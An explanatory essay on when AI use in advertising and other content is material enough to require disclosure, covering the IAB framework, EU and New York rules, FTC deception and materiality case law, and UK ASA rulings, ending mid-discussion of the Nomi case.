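# When AI use in content is material enough to require disclosure

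## What AI involvement means and why disclosure is disputed

Generative AI is software that produces images, video, speech, music or text in response to instructions. Publishers use it for tasks ranging from removing hiss from a recording to making a whole film from a typed description. *AI involvement* means any such use in making or altering content. *Disclosure* means telling the audience, in a form they can perceive, that AI was used and how.

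Much of the argument about disclosure comes from advertising, where AI use is already common. In a study by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade body for online advertising, and the research firm Sonata Insights, 83% of advertising executives reported using AI in the creative process, up from 60% in 2024 (PPC Land, 2026). Resemble AI, which sells tools for detecting AI media, examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and flagged AI media in one of every 11 files. Only 2 of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use (Rijo, 2026). Detectors make mistakes, and the company has an interest in the subject. The count also doesn't show how many of those files needed a disclosure, which is the matter in dispute.

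### The range of AI involvement

At the light end, AI does work that sound engineers and retouchers have long done with other software. For example, a podcast advertiser uses it to remove background noise and even out the volume without changing the speaker or the words. This example comes from the first version of a voluntary disclosure framework for advertisers, which the IAB (2026) published in January and replaced with a second version in August.

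A supplement company relies more on AI when it photographs its bottles and has AI place them in kitchens, gyms and outdoor settings. The pictures show the real bottles in places that don't exist. A furniture retailer in the same framework takes no photographs. It types prompts, the instructions an image generator works from, and gets back pictures of its furniture in furnished rooms. Because the software also generates the image of the product, it may get the colour, the fabric or the depth of the seat wrong.

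AI can also create or imitate people. In one IAB example, a fashion brand invents "Mia", a photorealistic influencer who posts on Instagram and answers comments. Under New York's advertising law, such a figure is a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated human likeness that depicts no actual living person. A cloned voice imitates a real person's voice. In another IAB example, a racing champion has authorised a clone of his voice, and the clone claims a track record at Daytona in the advertised car, although he never drove that car. A digital twin imitates a real person's whole appearance.

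A clothing brand might have AI draft hundreds of product descriptions, which its merchandising staff then check. Few shoppers would wonder who wrote that a shirt is machine washable. They would care if the shirt shrank, but the problem then would be a false claim, and the IAB explicitly says that disclosing AI authorship does not fix one.

The risk of misleading people does not rise with the amount of work AI does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act, describe a cheese advertisement in which AI-generated mice argue in human language about the best cheese. The advertisement is entirely AI-generated, but no viewer is fooled. Small edits can be more misleading. The IAB's framework lets a hotel remove tourists from footage of its property without disclosure,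 as routine post-production, though this might mislead a guest who books for the quiet. Context also matters. The Commission treats a replaced background in a product advertisement as a minor change in most cases, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may damage people's sense of what is authentic.

### Labels and machine-readable marking

A label is a short visible or audible mark that discloses AI use in content. Meta's reads "AI info". Google's new label, which *Google AI Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) described in early December, reads "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI". That wording fits both the supplement bottle and the invented sofa, so a shopper cannot tell from the label which kind of AI use the ad involves.

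Machine-readable marking, by contrast, can be read by software but not seen or heard by people. It consists of either metadata, which is information stored inside the file, or a watermark hidden in the image or sound, such as Google's SynthID. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a widely used metadata standard that records how a file was made.

Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, traces the path from mark to label in four steps. The AI tool embeds a mark when it generates the file. The advertiser or its agency declares whether the ad contains AI material. The platform reads any marks and may run its own detection software, and then it displays a label. Only software can find the mark in the file, so it doesn't inform viewers unless someone turns it into words, a sound or an icon.

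Re-saving, compressing or screenshotting a file strips out its metadata, according to the IAB's second version, and platforms mostly produce labels from C2PA metadata only when their own tools made the content. Metadata that survives can show that an AI tool was used on a file, but a person must still decide whether that use matters. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which appeared on genuine photographs that photographers had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. After they complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. The IAB accepts that labeling requires human judgment, and wants the metadata to include a field stating whether a human reviewer thought the ad needed a label.

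Lawmakers distinguish machine-readable marks from disclosure to the audience. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, must add machine-readable marks. The deployer, the person or body that uses the system professionally, must tell the audience about certain kinds of content, and under the Commission's guidelines it cannot rely on the provider's marks to do this. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that both duties began on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and a metadata label.

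### Three kinds of rule

Labelling rules differ in when they require a label. *Blanket labelling* requires one on all AI-generated content, or all such content of one type, whether or not it misleads. A bill pending in South Korea in August 2026 would require this for AI-generated photos and videos.

A second kind of rule requires a label on any content that falls within listed categories. The simplest example is New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, which applies to advertisements that include a generated person, whatever the person is selling. The EU requires labels on deep fakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. That definition works partly like a deception test, but the Commission insists that the criterion is separate from deception in EU consumer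 law, and a deep fake needs a label even if the deployer never meant to fool anyone. The rule the EU adopted doesn't cover every AI-generated ad, although AdExchanger's *IAB’s New AI Regulations Give Advertisers A Starting Point* groups the EU with South Korea as wanting a label on all of them.

*Materiality-based disclosure* requires a label only where AI involvement could mislead the audience about something that matters to them. The IAB's framework is the best-known example for AI in advertising. Under it, disclosure depends on whether there is a material risk that consumers will be wrong about what they see, hear or interact with, regardless of how many AI tools the advertiser used.

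These rules lead to different results for the supplement bottle. A blanket rule would require a label on the picture. The EU rule would not, as long as the generated kitchen leaves a true impression of the product. New York's would not, because the picture has no person in it, and the IAB's framework also exempts it. The rules also differ when a celebrity authorises a clone of her voice to read a scripted endorsement. EU law requires a label, but the IAB does not, reasoning that viewers understand an endorsement to be paid promotion. New York's statute does not cover the clone, because the celebrity is a real, living person.

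The IAB's rule does not strictly follow its stated principle. It requires a label on any realistic image generated from a prompt, however much a human refined it afterwards. A generated picture that matched the retailer's real sofa in every respect would still need a label, although it is hard to say what a shopper would get wrong about the sofa without one. In such cases, the framework requires disclosure because the image belongs to a listed category.

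### Two questions from advertising law

Advertisers used props and camera tricks long before generative AI, and the law that developed around them depends on whether an advertisement misleads people and whether their mistake affects what they do. Caroline Giegerich, who leads the IAB's work on AI, told AdExchanger that cereal advertisements use glue for the milk without labeling it. Viewers mistake the glue for milk, but this doesn't affect their decision to buy the cereal, as it would if the advertisement were for milk.

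US law distinguishes deception, which is whether an advertisement misleads people, from materiality, which is whether the false belief is likely to affect their choices. It judges both by the likely effect on a reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary member of the advertisement's audience. The IAB uses "materiality" more loosely, for AI use that could mislead people about what is "authentic, factual, or human-created". This definition combines the two questions and adds human authorship, which a shopper may not care about. Keeping the questions separate makes it possible to ask whether a false belief about authorship changes any choice.

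Both questions apply even when nothing is for sale. A reader decides whether to believe or share a news photograph, a voter judges a candidate's speech, and a donor responds to a picture of a flood. In each case one can ask what people came to believe, whether it was true, and whether they would have acted differently had they known. Outside advertising, the answers have no legal force unless another law applies. They are still a better guide to whether disclosure is needed than the name of the software, because they concern the harm that disclosure could prevent.

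### Wanting to know, and what knowing does

Most people say they want to know whether content was made by AI. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, 76% called it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, videos and text. That question did not cover who should help people tell the difference, or how. In a South Korean poll that asked about labels directly, 85.6% of 900 social media users thought AI-made content needed one, according to 진 (2026), in *AI면 AI라고 밝혀라*.

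Learning that AI made something changes how people judge it, even when the content did not mislead them. In the Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, respondents imagined a painting they really liked, then imagined learning that AI had made it. 49% said they would like the painting less, and 48% said their view would not change. The share who would like the work less was 38% for a song and 56% for a news article they had found informative. These are people's predictions about themselves, and they may react differently to a real label.

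The painting result may mean that viewers assumed a human painter and liked the work partly for that reason, so silence would have left them with a false belief about something they cared about. This is a process preference, which means caring how something was made even when the result is the same. Or viewers may have liked the image itself, and learning about the AI introduced an unrelated distaste. The first reading seems right for many buyers of paintings but rather strained for buyers of sofas. Because opinion is so evenly divided, neither reading describes the whole audience.

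The Commission supports disclosure, arguing that people who know where content came from can make informed decisions and are harder to deceive. The IAB argues for restraint because labels reduce clicks on ads, audiences learn to ignore labels they see everywhere, and unlabelled content gains credit it may not deserve. The IAB represents the companies that would bear the cost of labelling, so its account of that cost needs checking against the experiments. Its distinction between AI use that misleads and AI use that does not is still useful.

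### The order of the decision

The furniture retailer with the AI-generated sofa picture would first consider what the picture as a whole leads shoppers to believe, perhaps that the sofa exists, comes in that green, and fits a small room. It would then check whether AI has made any of that false. If the real sofa is darker or wider, the retailer would decide whether the difference would change anyone's choice, and could test the picture on shoppers if the answer isn't clear. If the picture is materially wrong, the retailer should correct it before considering a label.

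The law comes next, because some statutes require a label regardless of the earlier answers. Where the law leaves a choice, the retailer has to weigh how a label would affect the people who see it, including how they would then regard the unlabelled pictures beside it. Finally, the retailer must decide on the wording and placement, including whether to tell shoppers only that AI made the image or also that nobody photographed the sofa.

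## Finding what the content leads people to believe, and whether it is false

The furniture retailer's picture of a green sofa has no words, so the retailer needs a way to work out what shoppers will conclude from it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out a method for this in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that drew together decades of decided cases (FTC, 1983). The statement is still the test. According to *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC relied on it again in the AI policy it proposed in 2026. The test has three elements: there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, the FTC interprets it as a consumer acting reasonably would, and it must be material, which the next section covers.

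### What an advertisement claims

Under the "likely to mislead" standard, the FTC does not have to show that an advertisement actually fooled anyone, but it does have to establish what the advertisement claimed. This is easy for an express claim, because the words state it directly. The FTC has to infer an implied claim from the whole advertisement, including the order of its phrases and the kind of product. For example, the label on Listerine mouthwash had the line "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line recommending it for colds and sore throats. Neither line states that Listerine cures colds, but the FTC held that together they conveyed that claim.

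The FTC calls the overall message the *net impression*, and pictures and sounds contribute to it as much as words do. Quoting an appeal court, the FTC says it looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The law therefore covers AI images without words. Accurate text also may not make up for a false headline, since many people read only the headline. A seller who wins a customer's attention by deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. A retailer whose AI-generated advertisement makes a sofa look better than it is therefore can't rely on honest photographs on the product page.

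The reasonable consumer standard limits what counts as deceptive. In a 1963 case, the FTC said that bakers would not be liable just because a few people believed that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The AI-generated mice that argue about cheese in the European Commission's example are acceptable for a similar reason. Puffery, the obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, is also allowed, although the FTC refused to excuse a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" amid other inflated claims.

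But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. A practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive if it is material, and a seller whose message has two reasonable meanings is liable for the false one. If most shoppers take the generated sofa for an artist's impression but a significant minority take it for a photograph of the stock, the image can still be deceptive.

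When an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC reads the advertisement as an ordinary member of that group would. It judges a claim made to doctors by what doctors know, and a cure advertised to the terminally ill by how people who badly want to believe in it would understand it. A parent might see a generated video of a toy car leaping over a sofa as harmless fun, but a six-year-old might believe the toy can do that.

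### Half-truth and silence

Advertisers who don't mention AI use are omitting information, but the FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers. An omission misleads when it fails to correct a false belief that the seller's words, conduct or setting created. This is a half-truth, in which what the seller tells people is accurate but misleads them because of what is missing.

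The setting alone can lead people to believe something. In a case about the car dealer Peacock Buick, the FTC held that offering a late-model used car at close to list price leads some buyers to assume that nobody has used it in a way that would badly reduce its value. A dealer who doesn't disclose such use exploits that assumption. By the same logic, merely offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose.

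A case closer to the question of AI authorship involved a company called Leonard Porter, which sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska. FTC staff alleged that buyers took the goods for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this, and it was unwilling to infer it from looking at the goods. It said that elaborate proof was unnecessary, but that when inspection doesn't settle the matter, someone must supply evidence of what buyers think.

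A seller of AI-generated prints who doesn't say how they were made is in roughly Leonard Porter's position. Some buyers may assume a human artist made them, but the print alone doesn't establish that buyers assume this. If the seller adds "from our studio in Lisbon" and a photograph of brushes in a jar, not mentioning AI becomes a half-truth. The AI-drafted shirt descriptions, by contrast, leave buyers with no false belief about authorship for a disclosure to correct.

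The FTC can also require disclosure on the ground of unfairness, which does not depend on a false belief. For example, it requires sellers of home insulation to publish a standard measure of performance, because buyers had no common way to compare products and could not reasonably protect themselves. Someone who wanted a general AI label could make a similar argument, since generated images are hard to recognize by eye. But they would need to identify an injury, which is difficult when the image is accurate.

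### The sandpaper test

The leading case on simulation concerns three one-minute television commercials for Rapid Shave, a Colgate-Palmolive shaving cream. The company wanted viewers to believe that the cream could soften even sandpaper, and its agency, Ted Bates & Company, built the commercials around a "sandpaper test". To prove the cream's power, the announcer said, "we put it right from the can onto this tough, dry sandpaper". Viewers saw the cream go on and a razor immediately shave the surface clean.

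Sandpaper of that kind actually needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The surface on screen was also a *mock-up*, a prop shown in place of the real thing, made of plexiglass with sand stuck to it. Real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on the television of the day, so there was a technical reason to use a prop.

An FTC hearing examiner dismissed the complaint, finding neither point material. In December 1961 the Commission reversed that decision and found two deceptions. First, the cream could not do what the commercials showed. Second, the commercials used plexiglass, so even if Rapid Shave had worked as shown, viewers would have wrongly believed they had seen it work.

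The federal appeals court accepted the finding about the cream but refused to enforce the order, which it read as a ban on all props in television advertising. The FTC's lawyer had encouraged that reading by arguing that it would be deceptive for a prominent person to praise an iced tea on screen while drinking something else. In 1963 the Commission issued a narrower order covering only tests, experiments and demonstrations presented as actual proof. The court rejected that order too, holding that there is no deceit as long as the commercial portrays the product's performance accurately.

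By the time the Supreme Court heard the case, Colgate no longer disputed the soaking time. The Court could therefore assume that the cream worked and that the company had run the test, and ask only whether a seller may show viewers a fake version of the test while letting them think it is real.

Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, wrote for the majority that a seller may not falsely tell viewers they are seeing proof of a product claim, even if the claim is true. The commercials told viewers that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that they were seeing the experiment for themselves. The last claim was false whether or not the others were true. Colgate objected that buyers care whether the product performs as shown, not how the commercial was filmed. Warren answered by comparing the commercial with a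 false testimonial and a false certificate from a testing agency. In each case, even if the product is good and the seller has confirmed this for himself, he has falsely told the public that it can rely on something besides his word.

Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, dissented on this point. He thought that how an advertiser conveys a true claim on television is largely a matter of craft. This view has some force, since a viewer who buys a cream that works has suffered no obvious loss. Whether he has lost anything at all depends on whether the apparent proof influenced his choice, which is a question of materiality.

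The Court was not persuaded by the complaint that television can't show some true things without props. It expected advertisers to find a way to tell viewers that a test was simulated or, if they could not, to keep that commercial off television.

The Supreme Court did not condemn props as such. The appeal court had said it could see no difference between the Rapid Shave commercial and one that praises ice cream while showing a scoop of mashed potato. Warren thought the difference was clear. Actors may eat mashed potato that viewers take for ice cream, because nobody is offering the potato as proof of anything. But if the commercial focuses on the potato and invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves, it is like the Rapid Shave commercial.

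Under the working rule from this case, a simulation deceives when the advertiser offers it as evidence. The ordinary rule still applies, so a simulation also must not show the product doing what it can't do. A rough test for evidence is whether the advertisement would lose its reason for being believed if a drawing replaced the realistic picture. If so, the picture was evidence, and the audience has a false idea of where that evidence came from. If the advertisement would lose only some of its charm, the picture was an illustration.

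### Generated content offered as evidence

**Demonstrations.** Suppose that a cleaning company generates a video in which one wipe lifts red wine from a white carpet. The video has the same problem as Colgate's sandpaper test, and even less of it is real, since Colgate filmed a real razor scraping real sand off plexiglass. The company may have run the same test in its laboratory with the same result, but the Court assumed as much in Colgate's favour and still ruled against it. The company can film the test, or it can make clear in the video that the scene simulates a test it carried out. If the cleaner doesn't remove red wine, neither calling the scene a simulation nor adding an AI label will help.

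A before-and-after pair of faces in an ad for an acne cream conveys that a particular person used the cream and got this result. If AI made both faces, no such person exists. According to *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, a generated image that shows a better result than a cosmetic really gives is likely to mislead, and disclosing that AI made it doesn't correct the impression. Under the reasoning in *Colgate-Palmolive*, even an accurate result would be a problem if the advertiser passed it off as a real patient's.

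**Showing a product as better than it is.** In January 2026 a company trading as WiggyDog ran a Meta advertisement for a robot puppy called Wuffy. The film showed puppies wagging their tails, climbing out of a toy box and licking someone's hand, while a narrator said the toy had "completely fooled" a neighbour who was a vet. After 22 complaints, the ASA found that the claims and scenes together led viewers to expect a toy that looked and behaved like a real dog. WiggyDog offered no evidence that Wuffy did. The ASA upheld the complaints on 25 March 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

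The ASA did not determine whether the puppies were real, AI-generated or a mixture. It didn't need to, because footage of a live spaniel would have misrepresented the toy just as much. In *Wuffy and Other AI Dogs*, the US consumer group TINA.org did find signs of AI in an advertisement for the same toy, in which Wuffy was as small as a coffee mug in one shot and half the size of a child in another. Many buyers had complained that they received something more like a small squeaky toy.

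The sofa picture falls under the same heading if the real sofa is darker or has a shallower seat. If the generated sofa is accurate, the picture is permissible, like mashed potato standing in for ice cream in an advertisement. But even an accurate picture can be impermissible if the retailer lets shoppers zoom in on the weave and "see the quality for yourself", because the software invented the weave they are inspecting.

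A testimonial is valuable as evidence because it comes from someone other than the seller. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in force since 21 October 2024, directly addresses invented testimonials. In justifying the rule, the FTC cited reporting that generative AI makes fake reviews easier to write, and its announcement gave AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews by someone who does not exist, as reported in NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024).

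The rule prohibits a business from creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication, whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A business that runs a testimonial made by someone else, such as its agency, is liable if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was fake. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template dated December, puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation.

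It makes no difference that real customers share Sarah's opinion of the product. As with the sandpaper, the false belief is about where the proof comes from.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which are the agency's interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own, define an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser need only "appear to be" a person. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023), reads this as potentially covering virtual influencers, so that the advertiser can be liable for what they say. When an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have used it. Mia, the fashion brand's invented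 influencer, may model a jacket, but if she tells her followers that it kept her warm all winter, the claim is false because she isn't real and never wore it.

Two of the guides' provisions apply to content that mixes real and generated material. One makes it deceptive to attach another person's likeness to an endorsement if this misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser. If a real customer of 60 praises a wrinkle cream and the advertiser pairs the customer's exact words with a generated face of 40, the advertiser has changed what the testimonial is evidence for. The other provision concerns celebrities. In the guides' example, consumers are likely to believe that a racing driver who praises a tyre speaks from personal knowledge. The cloned voice that claims a Daytona record in a car the champion never drove encourages the same belief, which is false even though he permitted the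 use of his voice.

Under the guides, characters in obvious fiction are not endorsers, such as two shoppers chatting about detergent in a staged supermarket scene. AI-generated shoppers in the same scene presumably would not be endorsers either. A clear statement that Sarah is a generated character might likewise stop people from believing she exists. But the FTC does not accept a disclosure that the rest of the advertisement contradicts, and "I lost ten kilos" contradicts the statement that she is generated.

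Viewers don't treat a generated sunset behind a perfume bottle as evidence about the perfume. But if a hotel advertisement shows the same sunset over a generated beach, viewers will believe that guests can see that view from the terrace. So one can't classify an advertising image without knowing what is for sale. Classification is often simpler outside advertising, because a photograph in a news report, for example, is there as evidence that the event happened and looked like that.

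### The European average consumer

The EU's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers misleading actions and misleading omissions. An action misleads if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct". This is close to the net impression test. Traders must not deceive consumers about, among other things, the results to expect from using a product or the results and material features of tests on it, so the generated carpet video would probably be a problem under the directive too. The action or omission must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

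Under the directive, an omission misleads if the trader leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs, in context, for an informed decision. On its face, this goes somewhat further than the American half-truth rule, because the test starts with what the consumer needs to know rather than with a false belief the trader created. One could argue that a buyer of art prints needs to know whether a person made them, but the directive's text has no general requirement to mention AI.

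The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and courts take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Under its preamble, the test is not statistical and courts must use their own judgment. The American test is more protective on paper, because misleading a significant minority can be enough. A court in the EU could accept that a fifth of viewers took a generated film for real footage and still hold that the average consumer would not have. The difference is smaller where a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, since courts then apply the standpoint of that group's average member. Since 2022 the directive has also banned false consumer reviews and endorsements without any inquiry into the average consumer.

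### British rulings on AI-made advertisements

The UK's advertising rules come largely from the same directive. The ASA published its advice on disclosure on 29 May 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and noted then that it had no precedent. The UK has no blanket duty to disclose AI use. The ASA recommends that advertisers ask whether the audience is likely to be misled without a disclosure, and if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the advertisement's message or contradict it. Disclosing that a deepfake is there for comic effect, or that an influencer is AI-generated, may clarify the message. If a disclosure would contradict the main claim, the advertiser should remove the claim.

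The industry's own guide, the Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), is voluntary and creates no new rules. *AI and Deepfakes*, 2026 advice from the regulator, the ASA, repeats that the ASA's code applies however an advertiser made the content. It also warns that an AI celebrity endorsement convincing enough to mislead is likely to breach the code. Advertisers can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. When Google's automated tools produced an irresponsible advertisement for the underwear brand Stripe & Stare, the ASA held the brand primarily responsible.

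The Henry's Boots case shows how the ASA assesses content featuring an AI-generated person. The company's Facebook advertisement and website, both seen in November 2024, presented Henry as a cobbler of more than thirty years who was closing his workshop and selling his last handmade boots at up to 80% off. Pictures showed him at work. The ASA understood that the pictures were AI-generated and that Henry did not exist. It found that the text and images together would lead consumers to think that he had made the boots and that the business was closing. Nobody answered its letters, so it had no evidence that either claim was true. It upheld every point, including one about an unsupported lifetime guarantee.

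In both this ruling and the WiggyDog ruling, the ASA asked what buyers would believe about the goods and did not object that a label was missing. The case would have been harder if Henry had been real, had made the boots, and had used a generated picture because he disliked being photographed. The claim about the boots would then be true, and the dispute would be over whether shoppers took the picture as proof of it.

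The ASA took the same approach to generated people in two gambling cases. The company that made a TikTok advertisement for the betting brand Midnite argued that the man in it had no age because he was AI-generated. *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the ASA pointed to his "casual and youthful presentation" and banned the advertisement. Another betting company used a generated image of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold, who had strong appeal to under-18s. According to Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights September 2025* (2025), using a generated image was no defence because the rule covers "characters" as well as people. These rulings are about protecting young people rather than about deception, but in both the ASA considered what viewers would see and gave no weight to how it was made.

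### Whether a realistic image still claims to be a photograph

All of this assumes that people who see a realistic image infer that a camera recorded the scene. That assumption dates from a time when realistic images were hard to make without a camera. Audiences now know that generated images are common. If they stop believing that a realistic image came from a camera, a seller who shows a generated scene without comment creates no false belief and, under the FTC's account of omissions, has nothing to disclose.

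The law allows for this because it judges a failure to disclose by what the typical buyer expects, and expectations change. The ASA already sees relatively little difference, from the consumer's point of view, between many uses of AI and the actors, animation or CGI (computer-generated imagery) that advertisers used before. Few people think that a car in a commercial actually drove up the side of a building. Leonard Porter also gives some support, because the Commission would not infer from the look of a carving that buyers thought a native Alaskan had made it. It is therefore not obvious that one may infer from the look of an image that viewers think it is a photograph.

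There are good reasons to resist this conclusion, at least for now. Knowing that many images are generated is different from knowing that this one is, and people who can't tell will often still assume that a realistic video was filmed. Under US law, content can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority. An advertiser who targets older people would have to ask what they expect, which may differ from what its own designers expect.

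The complaints are weaker evidence for this than they seem. STV News reports in *'Robot puppy' Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* that ITV News found several products advertised with AI videos whose buyers received something very different. Those buyers evidently believed that the videos showed the goods, but a careful drawing can create the same belief, and Wuffy's narrator also insisted that it was true. The complaints therefore show that people still trust pictures of products, but not how many people think a camera took them.

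If the legal standard follows whatever consumers have come to expect, each undisclosed fake makes the next one a little less deceptive in law. The sellers who did most to erode the public's trust in pictures would be the first to benefit, and honest sellers would lose because a genuine film of a genuine test would no longer persuade people. A European court is probably better placed than the FTC to prevent this, because it has to judge what the average consumer may reasonably expect and is not bound by how many consumers actually expect it.

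Much of the dispute disappears once one separates what people believe about how a picture was made from what they believe about the product. A shopper who assumes that a sofa picture is AI-generated still expects a sofa of that colour, just as readers of old mail-order catalogues expected the boots to match the engraving. Changing expectations about AI therefore don't excuse a false picture of the goods. They also do little to excuse an advertiser who expressly vouches for the scene. If an announcer says he is putting the cream on this sandpaper, viewers have his word that it is happening, whatever they think of television in general.

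The remaining case is a realistic scene that nobody claims is real, such as an AI-generated family enjoying a holiday at an accurately depicted real resort. Some viewers will think that a family like this went there and had a good time, and others will assume the people are models, as in other advertisements. An advertiser or regulator who needs to know how many viewers believe each will have to ask people who see the picture.

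## Deciding whether the false belief would change a choice

Suppose the resort surveys people who saw its advertisement and finds that a third of them think the AI-generated family really stayed there. Under US law, the advertisement is deceptive only if their mistake is *material*, which for the FTC means likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. If a traveller would have booked the same room at the same price knowing that the family was AI-generated, the mistake was immaterial.

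Conduct includes using a product as well as buying it. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter, which affected what owners did with cars they already had. An AI-generated assembly video that puts a bolt in the wrong place would be similar, since customers would follow it after buying the product.

Materiality also establishes injury, and the FTC calls the two "different names for the same concept". If consumers would have chosen differently without the deception, the FTC counts them as injured and looks for no further proof.

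### What the FTC presumes

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business wouldn't pay to advertise something it thought buyers didn't care about. It also presumes that an implied claim is material if there is evidence that the seller meant to make it, and that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary buyers needed the information. Claims that significantly involve health or safety are also material. Information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy, cost, durability or quality, may be material too, depending on the facts.

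The presumptions easily cover the worst uses of AI. The generated before-and-after faces concern whether the acne cream works, and colour and size are central characteristics of a sofa. The resort's family is a harder case, because a picture rarely makes an express claim and the FTC says it takes special care over materiality when a claim is only implied. Unless the resort meant viewers to think the family was real, the FTC would probably need evidence of materiality. It gives three examples of evidence that would be enough: a higher price for products with the advertised feature than for comparable products without it, a reliable consumer survey, or credible testimony.

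An advertiser can rebut a presumption of materiality, and the FTC has committed to considering any relevant and competent evidence against one. In the two leading appeals on the point, the advertisers tried to rebut the presumption and failed.

### Cheese slices and back pills

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing sales of its processed cheese slices, Kraft Singles, to cheaper imitation slices. It responded with advertisements about the five ounces of milk in every slice and children's need for calcium. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removes about 30% of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC found that the advertisements falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than imitation slices. A federal appeals court upheld the findings in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v.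 Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Flaum, 1992).

Much of the evidence came from Kraft. In its own surveys, 71% of respondents rated calcium as extremely or very important in their decision to buy Singles. Kraft kept running the advertisements after the broadcaster ABC, its own advertising agency and a consumer group raised concerns about them. One executive wanted the wording left alone because the business was growing for the first time in four years. The FTC inferred that Kraft thought the calcium claim sold cheese, and the court found this inference reasonable. For the comparison with imitation slices, the FTC relied on internal documents showing that Kraft intended the comparison, and on sales that rose even though Singles cost about 40% more.

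Kraft objected that its surveys showed that people cared about calcium, but not that they cared whether a slice had 100% or 70% of the calcium in the milk. In another of its surveys, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they knew about the loss in processing. Flaum held that the FTC could reasonably infer from the importance of calcium that overstating the amount would affect purchases. Expert witnesses had also agreed that consumers would prefer the slice with the full amount.

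Kraft's objection has more force when the subject is AI. Like the 71% figure for calcium, the Pew finding that 76% of Americans think it important to be able to tell AI work from human work concerns a general subject, not a particular claim. Nearly everyone who wants calcium wants more of it, so it is fairly easy to infer how a calcium claim would affect their choices. It is much harder to infer from a general wish to recognise AI how someone would choose a hotel room. But the 1.7% figure was a poor measure too, because a shopper can go on buying Singles and still have paid a premium for an advantage that didn't exist. It isn't enough to ask whether people would walk away, since they might also pay less or pick a rival.

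The other appeal concerned Doan's, a back-pain pill. From 1988 to 1996 its owner advertised that Doan's was effective for back pain and contained an ingredient that other over-the-counter painkillers lacked. Both statements were true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better than its rivals, and the company had no evidence of that. The implied claim was intentional and concerned efficacy, so the FTC could presume that it was material. After Novartis, which had inherited the brand, produced contrary evidence, the FTC went beyond the presumption and relied on experts from both sides and on consumer and market studies. Henderson (2000), in *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission*, accepted this evidence as sufficient.

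Novartis argued hardest that Doan's market share had grown little or not at all during the campaign. Henderson replied in a footnote that a claim doesn't become immaterial because the advertising was unsuccessful. The footnote is loosely reasoned, since it defines materiality as likelihood to mislead, which is a separate element. The conclusion is still right, because the claim could have kept the brand from declining even if its share stayed flat.

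Sales figures can also mislead advertisers who use AI. Suppose a company runs a filmed commercial in one city and an undisclosed AI-generated one in another, and sells the same amount in both. Viewers in both cities thought they were watching film, so the result doesn't show whether that belief affected what they bought. The useful comparison is between viewers who know how the company made the commercial and viewers who don't.

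### The Nomi dispute

In 2015 the FTC's commissioners split over how much a presumption can prove without other evidence. Nomi Technologies sold shops a system that tracked customers' movements through their phones' signals. Its privacy policy promised that people could opt out on its website and at any retailer using the service. The website opt-out worked, but no retailer offered one. The FTC alleged deception and Nomi settled, with two of the five commissioners dissenting.

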